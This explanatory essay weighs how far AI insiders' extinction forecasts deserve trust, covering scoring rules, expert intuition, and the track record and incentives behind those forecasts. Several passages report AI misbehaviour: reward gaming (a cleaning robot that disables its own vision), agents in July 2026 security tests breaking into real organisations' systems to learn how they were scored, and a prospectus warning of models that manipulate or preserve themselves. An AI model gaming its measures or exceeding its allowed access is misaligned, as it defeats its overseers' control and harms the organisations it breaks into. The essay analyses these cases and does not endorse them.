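The remaining way to check a probability of extinction is to look at the forecaster's record on other questions. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is no reason to prefer A's number, because A may forecast everyday events well but exaggerate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

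Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two more forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set range evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but by their estimate it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

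The numbers come from a calculation in a footnote. F and G differ only slightly, and on only a fraction ε of events, where ε is G's minimum of 0.01. The gap between their average scores is therefore proportional to ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. The effect of luck on these averages is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of forecasts. Detecting the gap therefore takes a number of forecasts proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which are 100 million and a trillion when ε = 0.01.

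These formulas omit constant factors, which turn out to matter. On the same assumptions, the average logarithmic gap is about ε²/4 = 0.000025, and the variance of a single score is about 0.25. F has a 95% chance of leading when the gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages:

0.000025 = 1.645 × √(2 × 0.25 / N), so N ≈ 2 billion

The logarithmic case is therefore about 20 times harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and the Brier case about twice as hard.

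But most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. One of them may simply get a luckier set of events, and it takes billions of forecasts for this luck to average out. Forecasters can avoid the problem by answering the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where they agree, and luck on those questions cancels out. The variance that remains is only about 0.000025 per question, so

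N ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

F and G disagree only on the questions with a true chance below 1%, and there are only about 1,000 of these. The recalculated figures are not Narayanan and Kapoor's. They are only rough, because they rely on the thought experiment's assumptions and a standard approximation for averages.

| Score | Forecasts needed, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | Different questions, with the constants | Same questions |
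|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 2 billion | about 100,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |

G's exaggeration can also be detected without F's forecasts. If G gives 1% to 1,000 events because their true chances are lower, and those chances average 0.5%, only about five events should happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening. A's supposed habit of exaggerating by a factor of 10,000, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to introduce the problem, could therefore show up within a few hundred suitable questions.

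"Undetectable" is therefore too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall score can hide the habit, because everyday events dominate the score. A person also can't answer 100,000 questions. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that the Good Judgment Project studied over a million forecasts, but these came from thousands of volunteers. Software could answer that many, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for AI forecasters that generates its questions automatically. For people, several hundred questions about rare events would be more practical, though someone would have to find enough events that are independent and quick to resolve.

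For yes-or-no events, which include extinction, a proper scoring rule distinguishes between probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, given enough cases. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) therefore doesn't show that this difference is undetectable. It proves that proper scoring rules can miss arbitrarily large differences in how forecasts treat extremes, but the result applies to forecasts of a whole distribution, such as the probability of every possible flood height. Two such forecasts can disagree completely about how fast the probability falls off at extreme heights and still get almost the same expected score, because those heights carry so little probability. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a way to test the calibration of whole-distribution forecasts specifically on extreme outcomes, but the test requires observations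 of such outcomes.

So the scoring problem is less serious than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, and their case depends more on the reference-class problem. Even if A passed every test on rare floods, coups and market crashes, A might still be badly wrong about AI.

### Skill on related questions

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to someone who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the alien prediction, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with predicting alien landings.

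Hickman replies that people can build a record on questions much closer to extinction from AI. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, that is a reason to distrust their claim that AI is all hype. If a group of forecasters repeatedly predicts the pace correctly, they probably understand something about what drives progress. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well.

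How much such a record can support depends on which part of the estimate people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade. One believes it would cause extinction with a probability of 20% and the other with a probability of 0.2%:

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1%

They agree about when superintelligence will arrive, so they could have equally good records of forecasting AI milestones. Their hundredfold disagreement is about what happens afterwards, and neither has a record of forecasting that. Their records would be a good reason to trust one over the other if they disagreed about whether superintelligence was near.

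Some evidence also suggests that forecasters can handle small probabilities on ordinary questions. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman helped study whether precise numbers made geopolitical forecasts more accurate than vague phrases did. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he said the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. This counts against the idea that small probabilities are always arbitrary, but atrocities are far more common than extinctions. We would also need separate evidence to know whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

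Hickman's reply therefore holds for the parts of an estimate that resemble things people have already forecast. An insider with an excellent record of forecasting AI progress deserves more trust about when superintelligence will arrive, and somewhat more about extinction, because the probability of extinction depends partly on that arrival. But the record doesn't show that the insider has correctly judged how dangerous superintelligence would be.

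### Very low estimates

These difficulties apply equally to people who say the risk is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million has no better reference class than someone who puts it at 10%, and neither has a validated model. As Hickman points out, calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and a vaguer one than a number.

Survival could never confirm such a small figure. Dana needed 29 comparable decades without catastrophe to favour 0.1% over 10% by 20 to 1, but she would need about 3,000 to favour one in a million over 0.1% by the same odds. The lower two estimates are, the harder they are to tell apart, because survival is very likely under both.

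How a question is asked can also produce low numbers. titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so whatever the true risk is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 700, though the experiment doesn't show which.

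Narayanan and Kapoor say in another footnote that they don't address possible underestimation because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on freedom, and those who want the restrictions bear the burden of proof. This argument is about what governments need before they act, and it is not evidence that low estimates are more accurate.

A low estimate also has to fit with the speaker's other beliefs, just as Hubinger's does. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. Hickman uses the example to show how people revise their views, but the three numbers are inconsistent, so at least one has to change. The chance that the attack happens and catastrophe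 follows is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's estimate of the total risk.

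## What do insiders know, and how have their predictions fared?

Someone who says that AI will kill everyone within ten years is making several predictions at once. For the claim to come true:

- someone has to build superintelligence within the decade
- the system has to act against human interests
- the safeguards around it have to fail
- governments have to let it happen, or try to stop it too late
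- everyone has to die

Insiders know far more than outsiders about some of these steps and hardly anything extra about others.

| Step | What an insider can see | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | Unreleased models, the results of training runs, how much of the research AI already does | Superintelligence itself |
| It acts against human interests | Internal tests in which models cheat or ignore instructions | How a system behaves once it is much more capable than its supervisors |
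| Safeguards fail | Which safeguards exist, how they fail in tests, what the company plans to do next | Any safeguard in use on superintelligence |
| Governments do not stop it | The company's own dealings with officials | What governments do when a company is about to build superintelligence |
| Everyone dies | Very little, apart from tests of whether models could help someone make weapons | Human extinction |

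Insiders have their biggest advantage in predicting whether and when someone will build superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI systems the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capabilities. AI companies have the best data on this share, such as logs of who or what changed their code. If AI began to speed up research dramatically, capabilities could rise inside a laboratory well before outsiders saw the improvement in a product. An insider who says progress has accelerated may therefore be telling outsiders something they had no way of knowing.

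But the private evidence is presumably not decisive, because insiders who have seen it still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% rests on his judgment, so its value depends on whether his work has given him good judgment about such questions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who could size up a burning building without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he remained confident in his assessments even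 after the training school's statistics showed that they predicted almost nothing.

They agreed on two conditions:

- The environment is regular, so that there are reliable signs of what will happen next.
- The person has had a chance to learn those signs, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but public information gives them few reliable signs of which shares will rise, because prices already reflect that information.

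Kahneman and Klein also found that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, partly because expertise usually covers only some of the tasks in a job. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a company will do commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst can feel equally confident in both judgments, and clients may not notice when the analyst moves from one to the other.

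Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in an irregular environment and published the results in 2005. He recruited about 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts, and collected some 28,000 predictions about matters such as elections, inflation and war. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Simple rules that always predicted more of the same did slightly better still.

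Some experts in Tetlock's study had modest forecasting skill. They drew on many sources and doubted themselves, while the worst forecasters applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible. Access to classified information did not distinguish the better group from the worse one. This is probably the most relevant finding for AI insiders, because classified information is the study's closest equivalent to seeing an unreleased model.

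Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts in the study did badly but other people did worse. This undercuts people who cite the study as a reason to ignore experts. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving political forecasts at roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. The time horizon also matters. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

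Tetlock's experts were mostly forecasting politics and economics, though, and some parts of AI development are much more regular than either.

### Applying the conditions to each step

**Building superintelligence.** As developers have trained larger models with more data and computing power, performance has improved along fairly predictable curves, over several orders of magnitude of scale. Developers also learn within months whether a new model has improved as much as they expected. Insiders should therefore be good at predicting how well the next model will perform, and reasonably good at predicting the one after that.

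Whether insiders can predict superintelligence depends on what it takes to build it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", progress that needs an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. For example, video game studios often announce release dates that are too optimistic but rarely absurd. People predict insight badly, and mathematicians seldom even try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Insiders can extrapolate from experience if bigger versions of current models will be enough, but if superintelligence requires a new idea, they don't know when someone will have it either.

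Daily experience can also mislead people about how much AI is helping them. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and later ones are much better, but the programmers misjudged work they had just done themselves. An insider's impression that research is speeding up is therefore weaker evidence than a measurement.

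**Acting against human interests.** Alignment researchers get quick feedback on existing models. They can change how they train a model and test whether it cheats less. But they can't learn this way whether the same tests will be reliable for a system far more capable than the researchers themselves. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Even if the firefighters have decades of experience, none of it has taught them how this building will behave.

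Researchers who have watched several generations of models have an advantage over outsiders in judging which problems grow with capability. But their forecasts would have to extend those trends past the point where a system can recognise and outwit their tests. If researchers get no warning there, they will also get no useful feedback.

**Safeguards failing.** Some of what insiders know about safeguards is fact rather than intuition. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he would almost certainly know if it had one. Without his admission, outsiders might assume that a company that talks so much about safety must have a solution. His statement is strong evidence that Anthropic had no solution in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will find one before it is needed.

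Whether governments will stop dangerous AI is the kind of question that Tetlock's experts answered badly. A researcher who has spent ten years training language models has had no special practice at predicting what the US or Chinese government will do, and probably does no better than an attentive newspaper reader.

**Everyone dying.** Neither condition holds here, since there is no regular pattern to learn and no one has had any feedback. Whether everyone would die also depends on questions AI researchers don't study, such as how quickly a pathogen could reach remote islands or how long people could survive without trade. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer when they are wrong, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI similarly wrote that he didn't know his probabilities on literal extinction.

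So insiders' predictions about how soon powerful AI will arrive deserve more trust than their predictions that it will kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% combines the two, and listeners can't tell how much of it comes from the part he knows best.

### Predictions that have come due

Several insiders have made predictions about AI that people can now check. The best known came from Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, who told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025), and he allowed ten years at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026).

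In 2026, the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016 but still had too few. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be much worse.

His underlying claim about the technology did better, though people disagree about how much. Knowable Magazine (2026) credits him with foreseeing AI that matches or exceeds doctors at reading scans, and reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that US regulators had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. But the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, points out that most of these models look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

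Hinton's prediction did not come true within five years by either account, and whether it came true within ten depends on what "outperform" means. In 2025 he said that he had been speaking only about image analysis and, according to The Decoder, that he had overestimated how quickly the field would move.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI could do, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists. That advice was outside his expertise because it also depended on how radiologists spend their time and who pays them. Interpreting scans takes up only about a third of their working day, and Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton, and Gans recalls neither objecting.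 They had the same expertise as Hinton, so they may well have overlooked the same facts about radiology.

Hinton's mistake shows that someone can understand a technology extremely well and still misjudge how it will interact with the rest of the world, and most of the steps to extinction depend on that interaction. It doesn't follow that he is also wrong about extinction. Payment rules and hospital routines slowed down a helpful product, but they wouldn't slow down a superintelligence that was working against people.

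Dario Amodei made a more precise prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes him as saying he thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was due to come true by September 2025, but he had not said whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code. Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), chose the reading most favorable to Amodei, that he meant Anthropic's own code, and still doubted that the prediction had come true after seven months. By then, Amodei had suggested to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that Anthropic had reached 90%.

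A later figure from Anthropic supports the doubt. In June 2026 the company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, over a year after Amodei's prediction. If that figure counts code the same way his prediction did, he missed his deadline by at least eight months even at his own company.

Yet Claude's share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic. A prediction in March 2025 that little would change would have been much less accurate than Amodei's. He was wrong about the date, but right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his. Nobody can score his prediction about "essentially all" code, because he said only that it "may" happen.

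OpenAI has a better claim to a successful prediction. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. OpenAI chose the goal and judged by its own measurements that it had succeeded. This is good evidence that the company can plan its own work a year ahead, which is the grind that Armstrong and Sotala expect people to predict well, but not much evidence that it can predict events it doesn't control.

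Other predictions are still open or too vague to score. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and those five years are not over. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Those hedges make the prediction hard to score, and outsiders would need Meta's data to check it.

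These cases can't show how often insiders are right, because they are well-known examples and not a scored sample. Journalists like to revisit bold predictions that failed, so misses like Hinton's are easier to find than successes that drew little attention.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for when AI would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

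The predicted dates for AI's arrival were often fifty years apart, so many must be badly wrong whatever happens. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala saw this as weak evidence for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, close enough to attract interest but too far off to embarrass anyone during their career. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

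Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but others still repeat the original claim, as Sarma and colleagues did in 2026.

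Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest, and people outside the field expected it latest. The samples are small, and they don't show which group was right. The builders may have known something others didn't, or they may have gone into the work because they already thought it would succeed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* considers this selection effect real, and concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

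The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away is also less fair now. Someone who said in 2012 that it was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it between 2027 and 2037. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s. Always saying "twenty years" was a bad method, but it may turn out to have given roughly the right answer in 2012.

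### Warnings of harm

A warning needs a different test from a prediction, because people who hear it may act to prevent the harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

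Critics have treated OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model was certainly much less dangerous than the publicity suggested, and far more capable models are now freely available. But OpenAI had said only that people might misuse GPT-2, not how likely this was, and had described its decision to delay the full release as an experiment. If the company thought there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, it would have expected nine months to pass without any. The episode suggests that insiders may worry too much about a particular model, but a single case can't show whether they usually do.

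Insiders did better with their warnings that AI systems would break the rules their developers meant them to follow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues including Paul Christiano, described how a system might pursue its stated goal in ways nobody wanted. One example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. The general worry is older than today's leading AI companies. Armstrong and Sotala's review lists a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AI systems of almost any design would tend towards certain potentially dangerous behaviours.

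In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. METR investigated OpenAI's case and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Much like the cleaning robot, the agents went after the measure of success instead of doing the task as their developers intended.

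The 2016 warning had no deadline or probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast. But it described a specific kind of failure ten years before the incidents, when few people outside the field were thinking about it. Someone who believed the warning should have been less surprised in 2026 than someone who expected AI systems to do as they were told. The incidents are therefore a reason to take these researchers more seriously on whether AI systems will act against their developers' wishes and whether safeguards will hold.

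The July incidents are a much weaker reason to believe the rest of the claim. Human error played a part, since Anthropic's misconfigured tests gave the models access they should not have had. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal within a test, and people found out and stopped them. A superintelligence might be much harder to stop, but that was already the point in dispute before the incidents. The incidents also did not show how a system that breaks into a company's servers would go on to cause human extinction.

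## What besides evidence shapes what insiders say?

The July break-ins gave insiders new evidence, but what they say about extinction also depends on why they took the job, who their colleagues are, which shares they own and what their employer will tolerate. Critics usually mention the pressures to exaggerate the risk, but insiders also have reasons to understate it, and hardly anyone has measured either kind of pressure.

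### Who takes the job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI researchers' estimates may be too high because of who becomes an AI researcher. The belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons to enter the field. Someone who thinks the technology is that powerful can quite rationally expect that it might do enormous harm, and colleagues then keep reinforcing the idea. Selection was probably stronger still at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies began with the mission of developing AI without a catastrophe, which drew in many employees who shared that concern, according to a Greek explainer, Dnews' *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*

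Narayanan and Kapoor argue this without giving figures on what researchers believed before they joined. Without such figures, it is hard to tell selection from learning. For example, surveys find that people more familiar with safety research tend to be more concerned, but that would be true whether studying the problem worries people or worried people choose to study it. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned is hard to interpret for the same reason. Senior staff may know more, or they may have joined early, when few people who weren't already worried wanted to.

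Selection can also remove the most worried people. Someone who put extinction at 90% would be unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and an employee who came to believe it might leave. Jacob Coxon, who was very worried, resigned from Anthropic, so any later survey of its staff would not include him. AI companies may therefore employ few people who consider AI unimportant and few who consider the situation hopeless. If so, insiders' estimates would vary less than those of everyone who understands the technology. This argument is also untested, because nobody has published the estimates of people who turned the jobs down.

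The arguments that reach insiders are also filtered. Safety researchers earn credit for finding new ways AI could go wrong, and probably far fewer people make a career of finding reasons why it wouldn't. A person who has heard fifty arguments for danger and five against it has a lopsided sample, even if all fifty are reasonable.

### High numbers as a signal

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. This is plausible because stating a number takes little effort and nobody can check it. People in effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, have noticed that newcomers to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates after moving there. But this is an anecdote, and the newcomers may be meeting people with better arguments.

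Whether a risk estimate seems high depends on the audience. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider 15% about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. In most workplaces, that estimate would sound like science fiction, and someone who believed it might keep quiet to avoid looking foolish.

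They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Because the logarithmic score so heavily penalizes a forecast of zero for an event that then happens, a forecaster who is unsure should give an estimate at the higher end of their range.

Suppose someone finds three values for a risk equally plausible: 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but they would expect the best score from reporting the average:

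(0.01% + 0.1% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 3.4%

The person ought to put the risk at 3.4%, even though that looks inflated, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% already contributes 3.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the score rewards the average, but reply that the median may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". But the average is the relevant number for deciding whether to accept a risk.

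The pressure to avoid very low probabilities hardly applies to insiders' warnings, because nobody scores them. Forecasters who spend years on platforms that use the logarithmic score may get into the habit of avoiding such numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor present no data on this.

### Is the danger a sales pitch?

In September 2026 Anthropic was about to list on the stock market, so many people suspected that insiders were talking about extinction to sell shares. *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), a column in the Swedish publication Dagens PS, makes the charge most bluntly. Evan Hubinger's estimate was "more than 10%", which is not precise, but the columnist thinks he chose exactly ten per cent, rather than nine or eleven, because a precise number helps to sell. The columnist also hints that somebody paid to spread Coxon's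 post, mainly because it got 140 million views even though the account had hardly posted before.

Two academics made milder versions of the charge. One, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. She then asked why anyone would want to say such a thing, and pleaded with investors not to put money into the company if those were its values. Her second remark weakens her first, because if Hubinger's post gives investors a good reason to stay away, it was a poor way to market the shares.

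Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". She also gave other possible explanations, including differences in appetite for risk and in historical perspective. She called predictions "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. Most people who own shares in AI companies presumably want AI to turn out well, so wishful thinking should make them underestimate the danger.

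Some evidence on the marketing charge predates any prospect of a share sale. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, when it had about 150 employees in a cramped office. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), he read from his notes: "There is nothing fake or cynical about Anthropic's agita." These are one reporter's impressions, but he recorded them when he couldn't see why anyone would invest in the company. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A plan to sell shares in 2026 can't explain why people held these beliefs years earlier, though it might affect how often they repeat them.

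Some critics of the industry are also convinced that its leaders mean what they say. Jacob Ward, a journalist who has criticised the industry for years, said in Mother Jones' *Anthropic goes public. AI might go pop* (2026) that he had failed to foresee how "near-religious" the leaders would be about the utopia they expect. He thinks they accept the danger because they believe the reward will justify it.

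Anthropic's paid advertising is another test, because companies usually choose advertisements for their effect on customers. In September 2025 Anthropic ran a campaign with the slogan "Keep thinking", presenting its model Claude as a partner for people solving hard problems. Griffin praised it in *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign* for giving people a reason to want AI, after years in which the industry's message had been closer to "you're all going to die". If Anthropic thought fear attracted customers, it would presumably have used it in the campaign. But the campaign doesn't show what the company thinks attracts investors, new staff or politicians.

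Several leaders of other companies have played down the danger, which they would be unlikely to do if talk of extinction sold AI in general. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos called it overhyped. In 2023 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which earned more from the AI boom than almost any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

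The best reply to the charge that extinction warnings are marketing is that they help only a company that sells itself as careful. Anthropic built its business partly on the claim that it develops AI more responsibly than its rivals, so when its researchers warn of extinction, they also remind customers and recruits why they might choose a careful company. The charge is therefore more plausible for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

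Nobody knows whether the warnings raised or lowered the price of Anthropic's shares. In September, commentators speculated that the company's bankers might have to cut the valuation or postpone the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* Altman said that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" for OpenAI, though his company had already hinted that it wouldn't be ready that year. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* reports that the shares rose by more than a third when trading opened, and The Week's *Anthropic* reports that they fell below the offer price within days.

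The investor Paul Kedrosky described how fear might have increased demand for Anthropic's shares. He told Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that buyers saw a last chance to make money "before something even worse happens". But Anthropic also took in $33 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, which is enough to explain the demand. To measure the effect of the warnings, one would have to know what the shares would have sold for without them.

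Anthropic's prospectus is even weaker evidence of what anyone there believes. It mentions existential risk and the possibility that future models will manipulate people or try to preserve themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026). John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that such disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens, which is reason enough to include them.

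The money motive is also somewhat weaker at Anthropic than its valuation suggests. In October the company said that about a fifth of its stock, including earlier pledges by founders and employees, would go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Most of the stock would still belong to people who gain when the price rises, and Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the new fund.

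The claim that these warnings are marketing is a poor explanation of what Hubinger or Coxon believes, but it better explains why a company lets such statements stand. Anthropic declined to comment on Hubinger's post, and it would probably have done more if it had expected the post to ruin its share sale. Commercial interests can affect which beliefs the public hears without changing what insiders believe.

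### Help with the rules

Talk of danger might also help a company shape regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and run it for their own benefit, though economists still dispute how widely his theory applies. Mukunda, in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, adds that this is much more likely when the industry asked for the rules. Mukunda was writing about Altman's offer to give the US government 5% of OpenAI, but the same reasoning can apply to warnings. A frightened government might adopt expensive safety rules that a trillion-dollar company can afford and its smaller rivals can't.

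AI companies' public lobbying provides some evidence about whether they warn of extinction to get regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to set binding safety rules for large models. In September 2026, Altman, Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government promoted a hands-off approach. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters assessment that the largest AI companies want less regulation, or to shape the rules "as they are written". Companies can want both less regulation and influence over the rules, so their lobbying doesn't refute the theory. But if they were using extinction warnings to get regulation, they would probably have welcomed more of it by now.

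### Reasons to say less

Coxon alleges that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, but this is one person's account of private conversations. Marks's claim about senior staff is consistent with this, but he didn't say that anyone hides their concern.

Altman's public statements changed as one would expect if success made executives more careful about what they say. In June 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in 2024 didn't mention extinction. His company had become far more valuable by then, with more investors and regulators to reassure. He may also have changed his mind, and in September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

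Ordinary employees have reasons to keep quiet too. The Week reports that the listing made most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees millionaires, so anyone who frightened buyers risked their own money and their friends'. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. We can't tell how many warnings these agreements prevented, because unspoken warnings leave no record. Employees who believe their company is the most responsible one may also stay silent out of loyalty, since embarrassing it could help a less careful rival.

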